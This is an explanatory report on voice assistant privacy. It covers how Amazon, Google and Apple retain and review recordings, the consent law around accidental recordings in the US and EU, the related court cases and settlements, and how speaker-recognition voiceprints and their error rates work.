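The companies' main argument for keeping data is accuracy. Amazon says it needs real requests from varied customers so that Alexa can cope with different accents, dialects, vocabularies and rooms. The argument is serious because a recogniser trained mostly on one kind of voice will make more mistakes with others, and the people it misunderstands have to repeat themselves or give up. Lorlie Tesoriero created her voice profile because Alexa had trouble with her accent. Children's voices also differ from adults', and in 2023 Amazon defended keeping children's recordings until their parents deleted them, saying this helped it improve the service and let parents see how their children used it.

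Keeping accidental recordings can also help companies reduce false wakes. Google uses transcripts of them for this purpose, and a company that immediately discarded every one would have fewer examples to learn from.

These arguments justify collecting a good sample, but not keeping everyone's recordings indefinitely. Suppose that speakers with a certain accent make 2% of all requests and the engineers need 1,000 examples. A random sample would have to contain about 50,000 recordings, while the company could pay volunteers with that accent for exactly 1,000. Volunteers reading prompts do not sound like people raising their voices over kitchen noise, so some recordings from real homes would still be useful. However, the people who opt in to sharing recordings may not be the ones the recogniser serves worst. None of the three companies' privacy pages gives error rates by accent or age, or estimates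 how much accuracy would fall if the company kept less.

Users' control over training also varies. Amazon lets users stop it from using their voice recordings to improve its services, but it trains its models on "Alexa interactions" more broadly and describes no such control for anything other than recordings. Google may use a household's queries to train generative AI models while Home History is on. Turning it off stops this, but the household then loses its history after a day. Apple may use transcripts to fine-tune Siri, Search, Translate and its speech recognisers, and its notice mentions no way to refuse this and still use Siri.

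### Human review since 2019

Human reviewers check whether the assistant woke correctly, heard the words correctly and gave a suitable answer. Few users knew about them until 2019, when journalists reported on the practice at all three companies. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts how Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had thousands of workers transcribing Alexa clips. That July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and judged 153 to be accidental. This share, about 15%, is far above the 1% in the Garner case, but it can't be treated as a rate of false wakes because we don't know how Google chose clips for review or how the contractor chose which ones to give the journalists.

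Later that month, the Guardian published an account from a man whose job at an Apple subcontractor was to check whether people had meant to wake Siri. He said that accidental recordings routinely captured sensitive moments, including medical conversations, drug deals and sex, and that the sound of a zip was often enough to start one. He also said the recordings came with the user's location and contact details. Apple had never explicitly told users that people might listen.

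Apple suspended the programme within a week. At the end of August it apologised, made audio review opt-in and stopped keeping audio by default. It later settled a lawsuit over Siri recordings without admitting wrongdoing. Google also paused its review. It then let existing users confirm their audio setting before reviewers could listen to their recordings again, according to BetaNews' *Google to automatically delete more audio recorded by Assistant*. Amazon rewrote its settings page to disclose manual review and kept the review on by default, but let users turn it off.

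Today only Apple's own employees may listen to Siri audio, and only from users who have agreed, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. A reviewer may also see related details, such as contact names or a list of installed apps. The opt-in covers only audio, and Apple may review transcripts from any user. Similarly, Google's reviewers may read interactions with home speakers but need separate consent to hear them. The reforms therefore restricted reviewers' access to audio much more than their access to text, and a transcript of an accidentally recorded medical conversation could still reach a reviewer.

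Companies may also keep data longer after reviewing it. Apple may keep requests for more than two years if its staff have reviewed them. For Gemini on phones, Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, because it has already disconnected the reviewed chats from the user's account.

The Siri disclosures led to a criminal inquiry in France six years later. Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland, took his account to the French human rights league, which filed a complaint in 2025. That October, the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it had opened an investigation and assigned it to a police cybercrime unit. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then. An investigation is not a finding against Apple, and the practices Le Bonniec described predate the reforms of August 2019.

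### Who else can reach a stored recording

The account holder controls everyone's recordings, so Tesoriero's husband could play back hers. That doesn't mean he misused his access, but in an unhappy household an account holder could use the recordings to monitor someone. Anyone who can speak to the device may also be able to delete recordings by voice, as Trusted Reviews pointed out. Someone who needs recordings as evidence of abuse could therefore lose them by not copying them promptly.

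Recordings can also reach people by mistake. In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors and sent the conversation to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that Alexa had misheard a series of remarks as commands. No retention setting would have prevented this, because the device sent the message straight away.

Police can ask for whatever a company still has. After a man died at James Bates's home in Arkansas in 2015, investigators obtained a warrant for recordings from Bates's Echo. Amazon contested the demand until Bates, who was charged with murder, agreed in 2017 to release the recordings, so the case did not settle whether Amazon would have won. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year. Deleting recordings on a regular schedule is more dependable than contesting warrants, since a company cannot hand over audio it no longer has. A company that builds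 an assistant should decide in advance who checks such demands and how narrowly it will respond.

The best-known example of how intruders could reach recordings is a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point. In 2020 they found flaws in Amazon's websites that could have let an attacker see a user's Alexa voice history, among other things, if the user clicked a malicious link. The flaws were in parts of the site other than the voice history. Amazon fixed them and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. A company that lets customers review recordings online can limit such damage by asking for the password again before showing or playing them.

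### Whether assistants listen for advertisers

Many people believe that their devices listen to conversations to choose advertisements. Scientific American cites a 2019 survey in which 55% of Americans believed this of their phones, and a 2023 poll that put the figure above 60%. The belief combines the claim that companies use what people ask an assistant with the claim that they use what people say to each other nearby. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

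Voice assistants differ in whether they use requests for advertising. Google says that it may use the text of a request to the older Google Assistant, such as a question about the weather, to personalise ads, but never the audio. It does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads, although a request that plays a YouTube video falls under YouTube's own rules. Apple says that it never sells Siri data or uses it to build a marketing profile.

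Amazon's privacy page for Alexa is less direct, but outside researchers have tested what the company does. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal and colleagues simulated Echo owners with different interests, had each use Alexa apps that matched those interests, and compared the ads they received. The researchers concluded that Amazon used the interactions to infer interests, and that advertisers bid up to 30 times as much to reach some of the simulated owners. This is strong evidence about deliberate requests but none about overheard speech.

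Most of the evidence that background conversation influences ads is anecdotal. Plaintiffs in the lawsuit against Apple reported seeing ads for Air Jordan shoes, the restaurant chain Olive Garden and a surgical treatment soon after talking about them. Apple denied the allegations. In *Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026), a focus group participant described seeing rackets on Facebook Marketplace about an hour after a similar conversation. The researchers did not test the claim and treated it as a belief that affects how people behave.

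Coincidence would produce many such stories. Suppose someone mentions 20 products a day and sees 100 ads, and each ad has a one in 10,000 chance of matching any given one of those products. That person can expect a match about every five days (20 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 a day), and will remember it far better than the ads that matched nothing. Advertisers also choose many ads based on people's searches, purchases and location, which tend to concern the same things people talk about, so the true chance of a match is probably higher.

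Traffic measurements also count against constant eavesdropping, and Scientific American attributes the impression of it largely to confirmation bias. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo they took apart sent microphone audio only while its light was on. In *Panoptispy* (2018), Pan and colleagues examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly sent microphone audio, although a few sent images or video of the screen. Both studies are old, and testing some devices cannot rule out exceptions.

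An accidental recording is the one plausible link between the two claims. If the older Google Assistant woke by mistake and transcribed a remark about running shoes, it could treat the text like any other request, and Google's policy would allow that text to influence ads. At Amazon's rate of 2.4 false wakes a month, typically four seconds each, the assistant would record about ten seconds of speech a month. That could explain an occasional ad but not a pattern people notice every week.

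### Whether people find and use the settings

De Clark and colleagues had three evaluators score the privacy controls of a Google Home Mini, an Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook. Google scored 14 out of 14 for usability, and Alexa and Siri 13 each. For compliance with Canadian privacy principles, Siri scored 18 out of 20, Google 16 and Alexa 15. The usability scores are too close to separate the products. All three got full marks for making privacy settings easy to discover, but only because the test required only an entry point in the main menu, however deep the actual switch was.

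The researchers also timed three people aged 18 to 24 as they used the controls.

| Task | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Find information on data sharing | 80 seconds | 41 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Delete stored commands | 95 seconds | 38 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Check that a change had worked | 50 seconds | 29 seconds | 60 seconds |

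Siri's switch for storing audio was in the general privacy menu under "Analytics & Improvements", where participants did not expect it. On Alexa, the 36-hour delay made them doubt that the setting would work. Three participants are enough to show that a menu is confusing but far too few to rank the companies. Some reported ease-of-use ratings, such as 3.5 out of five, cannot be the average of three whole-number scores, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

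Campbell and colleagues analysed five online focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24, and their findings help explain why people leave the controls alone. Some participants rated their confidence with the settings at zero or said they did not know where to look. One was not sure that the mute button on their Alexa device worked, and others simply unplugged their speakers. Another participant, however, said they didn't really care how companies used their data.

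In *Privacy by Voice*, Campbell and Shrestha (2026) then surveyed 469 Canadians in the same age group. On scales from one to five, concern about privacy averaged 3.61, confidence in managing it 2.97, and trust in the companies and understanding of their practices 2.52. They also estimated how each attitude related to protective behaviour, such as deleting voice history, with the others held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with an increase of 0.37 standard deviations in protective behaviour, compared with 0.34 for concern, so confidence was the strongest predictor by only a very small margin. Trust and understanding had almost no direct relationship with behaviour (0.01) but a fairly strong one with confidence (0.43).

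The model explained only 24% of the variation in behaviour. Respondents reported their own habits, and because they were surveyed only once, the results cannot show whether confidence leads people to use the controls or using the controls builds confidence. About 40% of respondents said they rarely used a voice assistant, so they may have had little history to delete.

Promises of anonymity may not reassure people much. Zhang and colleagues found that anonymisation did little to reduce the perceived risk of sharing data with third parties, mainly because people doubted that companies actually anonymised the data. But the differences in their survey were modest. On a seven-point scale, average perceived risk rose from 4.55 for data that stayed on the home network to 4.89 for data sent over the internet.

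De Clark and colleagues recommend putting all of an assistant's privacy controls in one place, showing the retention period next to each switch, and stating whether a change applies to one device or the whole account. Campbell and colleagues recommend a receipt confirming each deletion. These changes are inexpensive and address the problems participants described, but none of the studies tested whether this would lead more people to use the controls. Protective default settings also help people who never open the privacy menu.

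## Getting consent to record account holders, other adults and children

In the United States, a company's right to record a conversation depends mostly on consent. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits anyone from intentionally intercepting a private conversation unless they take part in it or have one participant's prior consent. Most states have a similar one-party rule, but about a dozen, including Washington, California, Florida and Maryland, generally require everyone's consent. Under consumer law, the test is whether the company misled its customers. In *Garner v. Amazon*, the suit that Lorlie Tesoriero joined, the court has applied both kinds of law to accidental recordings.

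### The account holder

Anyone who sets up an Echo must accept Amazon's terms. In *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the account holders' wiretap claims because the account holders had consented to the recording. He reached the same conclusion about recordings made when the device activated by mistake, because the registration process had disclosed that this happens.

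Other companies can't count on the same result. In the Google Assistant litigation, eight claims remained after three rounds of motions to dismiss, including claims under the federal Wiretap Act and California's law on recording confidential conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*).

Amazon's account holders still had a claim under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. In July 2025 the judge allowed them to pursue it as a nationwide class, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a summary by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing them. A private plaintiff under the Act must prove an unfair or deceptive practice in trade or commerce, an effect on the public interest, an injury to business or property, and a causal link between the practice and the injury. Whether a practice is deceptive depends on its net impression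 on a reasonable consumer, and the plaintiff need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

On 31 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed this claim too. Most of the deception allegations failed because Amazon had disclosed the practice. Its registration materials explained how false wakes occur, and its FAQs had mentioned audio from before the wake word since 2014. Amazon had not published a false-wake rate, but it had told customers nothing that the rate would contradict. The plaintiffs objected that customers never have to accept the FAQs. Judge Lasnik answered that acceptance matters for a contract, whereas deception depends on all the information the company made readily available. He acknowledged that a company could make a necessary fact so hard to find that many customers would miss it.

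The judge assumed for the sake of argument, but did not find, that Amazon had misled people about what it did with false-wake recordings during part of the period and about how it handled deletion requests. Undisputed evidence showed that nobody had reviewed the false-wake recordings from the plaintiffs' accounts, and none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete a recording, so neither human review nor a failed deletion had injured them.

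The plaintiffs also argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. The judge was willing to treat this as an injury, but the plaintiffs had to show that it would not have happened without the deception. They offered no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading, so they could not show that the documents had caused the loss.

That requirement makes it hard to enforce honest disclosure through private lawsuits, because few people read terms of service. Without it, though, customers could collect damages for a statement that had no effect on them. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to reinstate the claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, which lists no later development,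 so it is unclear whether the judge has ruled.

A company building an assistant should explain on the registration screen itself that the assistant may wake by mistake and record people, how long the company keeps the recordings, and whether employees may hear them. It should also archive every version of its terms. Amazon had to produce the versions in force since January 2017, when the first of the named plaintiffs registered a device.

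### Another adult in the home

A partner who says "Alexa, set a timer" may never have seen Amazon's terms. Judge Lasnik held that recording such a request still does not violate the federal Wiretap Act, because Amazon is a party to the communication. Washington law requires everyone's consent, but he found that people imply consent when they deliberately speak to a device that works only by recording the command. The plaintiffs distinguished recording a command on the device from sending it to Amazon's servers. He rejected this distinction because the issue was consent to the recording itself, wherever Amazon made or stored it.

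Neither argument works for a false wake. Two people talking over breakfast are neither addressing Amazon nor using technology to communicate. Amazon therefore tried to show that the other speakers had consented in some other way.

One argument was that the account holder had acted as the other person's agent. It succeeded against Michael McNealy of New Hampshire. He and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together, he had let her act for him in anything to do with electronics, and he had asked her to set up particular functions. Her acceptance of the terms therefore bound him, and the judge dismissed his claim. Tesoriero had said only that she left technical things to her husband, when discussing who had unpacked and assembled the device. That did not prove she had authorised him to accept a contract for her.

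Amazon also relied on a clause in which the account holder accepts the terms for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". The judge held that the clause did not bind the remaining plaintiffs. They were suing under wiretap statutes, not enforcing Amazon's contract, and using an appliance someone else bought does not make a person a party to the purchase terms.

The last possibility was implied consent. In *State v. Townsend*, Washington's Supreme Court had held that people consent to a recording if they communicate by email or chat while knowing that the system may record them. Amazon could not prove that Tesoriero had such knowledge before she sued. After that she plainly knew about false wakes and kept living with the device, so the judge held that she had consented to later recordings and her claim covers only the earlier ones. On this reasoning, a partner who learns about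 false wakes from the news and stays in the home may lose protection as well, even if the account holder refuses to unplug the speaker.

Amazon also argued under Washington law that an Echo is not designed to record conversations meant for other people. The judge held that the device is designed to record speech and that whether it recorded by accident is irrelevant. Amazon further argued that false-wake recordings are too short or unintelligible to count as private conversations. The judge saw some merit in this, since Washington law excludes recordings that consist mainly of unintelligible sound, but a court would have to examine each recording. This argument could matter a great deal in practice because false wakes typically last only a few seconds.

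The federal claims about false wakes also survived. Amazon argued that it had not intercepted anything intentionally. Each false wake is a mistake Amazon tries to prevent, but it sold the devices knowing that some recordings would be accidental. Judge Lasnik left a jury or other fact-finder to decide whether that amounts to intent, and whether the plaintiffs should have known that the device might record them.

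Even if the recordings were intentional, the federal one-party exception could defeat some of these claims. If Tesoriero was talking to her husband, one participant in the conversation had accepted Amazon's terms. The court quoted the exception in its order but did not consider whether an account holder's consent satisfies it during a false wake.

Ricky Babani can pursue claims under Florida law, and Caron Watkins under Maryland law, because Amazon did not analyse those states' statutes separately. This therefore gives little indication of how either statute applies to false wakes.

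Other speakers have stronger wiretap claims than account holders, but their claims are harder to pursue. In 2025 the judge refused to let them sue as a class, partly because they had no way to count the unauthorised recordings of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). To sort the recordings by speaker, someone would have to listen to them all or software would have to recognise the voices, and both would intrude further on the people in the home. Without a class, each plaintiff must sue individually over what may be a few seconds of audio.

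A company that wants other adults' consent has to reach them directly. It could ask each household member to accept a short notice on their own phone, and it could offer guests a spoken explanation. Under Washington law, a participant can also get consent by announcing the recording to everyone else, as long as the announcement is recorded too. Nobody can announce a recording caused by a false wake, because it begins without warning.

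### A child

Children's consent is even less certain. According to PPC Land (2026), the plaintiffs in the Google case included a child without a Google account and argued that children cannot consent to being recorded. The case settled before a trial could test that argument. A company also cannot safely assume that the parents' acceptance binds the child. In *B.F. v. Amazon*, a 2021 decision that Judge Lasnik cited, a federal appeals court refused to hold children to an arbitration clause in the Alexa terms their parents had accepted.

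Some US courts let parents consent to a recording on behalf of a young child. They developed this rule mainly for parents who secretly recorded telephone calls out of concern for the child's welfare, so it is a poor fit for recordings caused by a false wake. Where one participant's consent is enough, recording a conversation between the child and the account holder may not require the child's consent.

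The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and its Rule (COPPA) set separate requirements for online services directed to children under 13, and for general services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information. The company must normally send the parent a notice explaining what it collects and why, and get consent in a way that makes it likely the person agreeing is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a payment card transaction and a check of government identification.

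An ordinary smart speaker is a general service, so the duty may begin only when a parent creates a child's profile or turns on a children's version. Requiring approval for every song a child asks for would be impractical, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, relaxed its approach to short voice requests in 2017. The amended Rule now contains an exception. A company does not need parental consent if it meets all of these conditions:

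- It collects a recording of the child's voice and no other personal information.
- It uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request.
- It does not disclose the recording to anyone.
- It deletes the recording immediately after responding.

The company must also explain the practice in its online privacy notice. An assistant does not meet these conditions if it asks for the child's name, which is other personal information, or keeps the audio to improve speech recognition, which is a second purpose. A service that stores recordings until a parent deletes them needs the parent's consent.

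A false wake does not fit the exception, because the child has not made a request. If a child's shout wakes a speaker in a home where the company has no reason to expect children, COPPA may not apply. On a device set up for children, the company would have to rely on the parent's earlier consent, so the notice to parents should describe accidental recordings. That consent would not cover a visiting friend, who has different parents.

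The FTC published the amended COPPA Rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. A parent can therefore let a child use an assistant without letting the company pass the recordings to an outside AI developer. The amendments also add voiceprints to the definition of personal information and tighten the limits on retention. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, because only the FTC and state authorities can enforce it.

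### The Apple and Google settlements

Apple and Google both faced class actions over accidental recordings after the 2019 reports about human review, and both settled. In *Lopez v. Apple*, the plaintiffs alleged that Siri recorded private conversations after unintended activations and that Apple shared them with third parties. The Google plaintiffs made similar allegations about Google Assistant and said that Google used the recordings to improve speech recognition. Both groups also alleged that the recordings led to targeted advertising (CBS News, *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*; Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Both companies denied wrongdoing.

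| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | 17 September 2014 to 31 December 2024 | 18 May 2016 to 19 March 2026 |
| People covered (US only) | Owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained or shared after an unintended activation | Buyers of Google-made devices; also Assistant users and members of their households whom a false wake recorded, or whose communications went to outside reviewers |
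| Formula | Equal amount per device, capped at $20, for up to five devices | Four points per device for up to three devices; one point for a person in the recorded group |
| Payment per device | About $8 | Not yet fixed |
| Final approval | 2025 | 13 October 2026 |

The Apple terms come from the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), and the Google terms from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. Sources give different dates for the Apple settlement's final approval. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported the order on 4 September, while *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, published by Lowey, a law firm for the plaintiffs, gives 16 October. According to CBS News, claimants received about $8.02 per device, up to $40.10.

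Google's payments had not begun when Rijo reported the approval on 19 October 2026, because the court still had to enter a judgment. Lawyers will receive about $22.7 million in fees and $1 million in costs, and the four named plaintiffs will receive $5,000 each. If administration costs $1.7 million, the estimate PPC Land reported in January, about $42.6 million will remain for 1.49 million claims, an average of about $29 each. The amount per device depends on the mix of claims. If every claimant had bought one device and claimed nothing else, each would receive $29. If half had done so and the other half had claimed only because the Assistant recorded them, each buyer would receive about $46 and each recorded person about $11. Published estimates for one device also vary widely, from $18 to $56 in Rijo's article and from $32 to $80 in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026).

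A settlement does not establish whether a company broke the law. According to the notice to Google's users, the court had not decided who was right, and settling let both sides avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Neither settlement shows that accidental recordings influenced advertising, because no court tried that allegation.

The settlement payments and claim counts don't show how much harm was done or how many people were recorded. To claim from Apple, people had to confirm under oath that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation, which many would never have noticed. Google received 1.49 million claims, while an estimated 266 million people were eligible for its recorded group. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that Google's $68 million settlement was between 15% and 57% of the damages they might recover, which implies total damages of about $120 million to $450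 million. Google disputed those estimates.

The Apple and Google settlements also differ in which other speakers they cover. The Apple plaintiffs originally sought to represent members of device owners' households, but the settlement covers only people who owned or bought a Siri device. Google's includes members of a user's household, but a guest qualifies only if they use Google Assistant on a device linked to their own account.

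### The European rules on recording

In the European Union, a company has to satisfy two laws. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. The main exception is for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. For each purpose for which the company uses personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a legal basis, such as consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh.

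The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how these laws apply in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but regulators can be expected to. Under them, a company does not need separate consent to access the device when carrying out a request, and its contract with the account holder can usually justify processing that person's data. Using the recording to train a speech recogniser or choose advertisements normally requires consent. GDPR consent has to be a clear affirmative act, so if consent were the legal basis for human review, a setting that allows it until the user turns it off would be hard to defend in the EU. Recognising a person by voice brings in the stricter rules of Article 9.

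With a false wake, nobody has requested a service, so the company cannot rely on the exception for explicit requests. Under the guidelines, a company that learns of an accidental recording should check whether it has a legal basis for each use of the data, and otherwise delete it. Cloud verification therefore matters legally, because the company learns that a recording was accidental when its server rejects a false wake. Keeping such a recording to train a better detector would need its own justification.

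In Washington, staying in a room after notice that a smart speaker may record may imply consent under *Townsend*, but it is not the affirmative act that the GDPR requires. If a company relies on consent to offer an online service to children, the GDPR requires a parent's approval for those under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13. If the company relies on a contract instead, national law determines whether a child can make one.

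The Board adopted the final version of these guidelines in July 2021. In 2024 it completed broader guidance on Article 5(3), *Guidelines 2/2023*, which confirms that the rule can cover information a device's sensors produce and hold only briefly, so temporary storage alone does not exempt an audio buffer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules on access to personal data on devices into the GDPR and adding exceptions. The existing rule applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a change and it takes effect, so a company should check the proposal's status before launching a product.

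### A dinner guest recorded by a false wake

Suppose a host has an Echo that responds to "Amazon". At dinner, a guest asks for the "fresh parmesan", and the Echo mistakes the phrase for its wake word. The guest then tells the host that he isn't drinking because he has started taking antidepressants. The Echo records eight seconds of this, the server makes the same mistake, and Amazon stores the recording. The host accepted Amazon's terms, but the guest has never heard of false wakes.

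**In Washington State**, the guest has a plausible claim. The conversation was private and intelligible, and on Judge Lasnik's reasoning it does not matter that the recording was accidental. Everyone in the conversation had to consent. The host did, but the guest never authorised the host to accept terms for him and did not know the device might record him. If he had known and kept talking beside it, Amazon could argue he had consented. If his claim succeeded, he could recover actual damages, including for mental suffering, or $100 for each day of violation up to $1,000, plus legal fees, under Washington's statute. One recording on one evening might therefore bring only $100 if he could not prove a greater loss.

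**In New York**, he would probably lose. The state's eavesdropping law prohibits intentionally recording a conversation without the consent of at least one participant. The host was a participant and had accepted terms that disclosed false wakes. The result could change if the host had been in the kitchen while the guest spoke to another visitor, because nobody in the conversation would have consented. Amazon could still argue that the recording was not intentional. The federal Wiretap Act, which applies in both states, raises the same issues of consent and intent.

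**In the EU**, the host's acceptance might count as consent to Amazon accessing the device, if the request was clear and specific enough, but Amazon also needs a legal basis for using the guest's data. It has no contract with him, and he has not consented. Amazon could argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking a second or two of sound for the wake word. That argument is much weaker for storing the remark, especially since the GDPR gives health information extra protection. The exemption for purely personal or household activities may protect the host, but it does not cover Amazon.

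Because the server accepted the false wake, Amazon may not know that the recording was accidental until someone reviews it. The guest can ask Amazon for a copy or for deletion, but the recording is in the host's account and Amazon may not be able to tell whose voice it is. The guest could help by giving the date, time and address. It would usually be quicker to ask the host to find the recording in the Alexa app and delete it, if the guest doesn't mind the host hearing it again.

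## Making a voiceprint and protecting it

Amazon could find the dinner guest's remark by his voice only if it had a sample of that voice for comparison. With one, software on a small chip can make the comparison in about a second, without transcribing his words. Assistants use this comparison to play the music of whoever is speaking. Anyone else who holds the data can use it to recognise the same person in other recordings.

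### From sample phrases to a stored voiceprint

A speaker recogniser uses a neural network to turn a stretch of speech into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers train the network on recordings of thousands of people, adjusting it until clips of one person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. They don't need to retrain it for each customer, because a well-trained network also separates voices that were not in its training data.

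*HyVox* (2026) describes a recogniser for small household devices that works as follows.

1. A new user speaks, for 60 seconds in the tests. The software cuts the recording into 29 overlapping windows of three seconds each.
2. The network converts each window into 32 numbers. The software subtracts the part that all voices have in common and scales the list to a standard length.
3. It averages the 29 lists into one, which is the stored voiceprint. This takes up 64 bytes, less than a short text message.
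4. When someone speaks later, the software averages the embeddings of the latest three windows and compares the result with every voiceprint on the device. It accepts the best match if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise treats the speaker as a guest.

The score is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

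where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that a user's voiceprint was (0.6, 0.8). A new recording at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one at (0.96, −0.28) would score 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352. At a threshold of 0.78, which is about where *HyVox* balances its errors in a two-person household, the device would accept the first speaker and reject the second.

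A voiceprint is averaged over several phrases because each phrase has its own mixture of sounds, and a voiceprint made from only one would partly describe the phrase rather than the voice. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) therefore assumes several recordings per person. It also distinguishes active enrolment from passive enrolment, in which the device builds the model from ordinary use. Passive enrolment saves the user effort, but if the recogniser mistakes a visitor for a family member and adds the visitor's speech to that person's model, later matches will be less accurate.

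### What the error rates measure

A recogniser can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between recordings of one person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for accepting a match lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. This is convenient for comparing recognisers, but a product can use a different threshold. A bank would accept more false rejections to get fewer false matches, while a music service might prefer the opposite.

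Most published figures come from VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. On its standard test, the equal error rate fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with a neural network, according to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026). *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.35% using four-second clips, with a model trained on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. On a harder test, in which both speakers in each pair have the same gender and nationality (*Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, 2026), the model's rate was 1.06%. When Borodin and colleagues degraded the standard recordings in 26 ways, such as compressing them as a phone network would, the rate rose to 1.99%.

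These figures depend heavily on the test. The model that Borodin and colleagues started from has a published equal error rate of 0.29% on whole recordings, but they measured 1.60% when they ran its public version on four-second clips. Voice commands are often shorter than four seconds. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a recogniser designed for short speech.

| Speech available | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb1 standard test | VoxCeleb1 hard test | CN-Celeb (Chinese) |
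|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 9.1% | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| One second | 3.8% | 6.4% | 17.6% |
| Two seconds | 1.7% | 3.3% | 14.2% |
| Whole recording | 0.7% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

A wake word lasts roughly half a second to a second, and "Alexa, set a timer" takes about two seconds. On these figures, a recogniser that is wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons when it has a whole recording is wrong in about 1 in 11 when it has half a second. The Chinese error rates are higher at every length, but this does not show that Chinese speakers are harder to tell apart, because CN-Celeb draws on many kinds of web speech.

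A shared speaker has to choose among everyone enrolled and also reject guests, which is a different task from comparing pairs of clips. *HyVox* tested this in 20 simulated households of each size, using about nine seconds of speech per decision. The table also includes a larger network that the researchers ran on an ordinary low-power chip, where it used more than seven times as much energy per decision (28.7 millijoules against 3.8).

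| People enrolled | *HyVox*: members correctly identified | *HyVox*: equal error rate for guests and members | Larger network: members correctly identified | Larger network: equal error rate for guests and members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 7.2% | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 98.0% | 9.3% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.6% | 2.4% |

Telling members apart is much easier than rejecting guests. A member's own voiceprint only has to score higher than the others, but a guest has to score below the threshold against every voiceprint on the device. Real homes are probably harder than the simulated households, which consisted of unrelated volunteers reading sentences aloud. Only about a tenth of the guest tests used someone with the household's accent. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*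 (2021) points out that people who live together tend to share accents and other features of their voices, and a visiting relative who shares them is harder to reject than a stranger.

### Four people and 1.18 million people

Suppose a device has a false match rate of 1% and four people have enrolled. When a stranger speaks, the device compares the voice with all four voiceprints. A wrong match might let the stranger hear one family member's messages. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Even if they aren't, the chance cannot exceed 4%, the sum of the four separate chances.

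In the *HyVox* results, the threshold that let in 5.5% of guests with two people enrolled let in 32.1% with 20 enrolled. If the comparisons were independent, it would have let in about 43%. One likely reason for the lower figure is that a guest whose accent differs from the household's will sound unlike all its members. The errors still grow quickly, so *HyVox* raises the threshold as more people enrol. An auditor should test a device with as many voiceprints as it allows, since a result from a two-person household is a poor guide to a large one.

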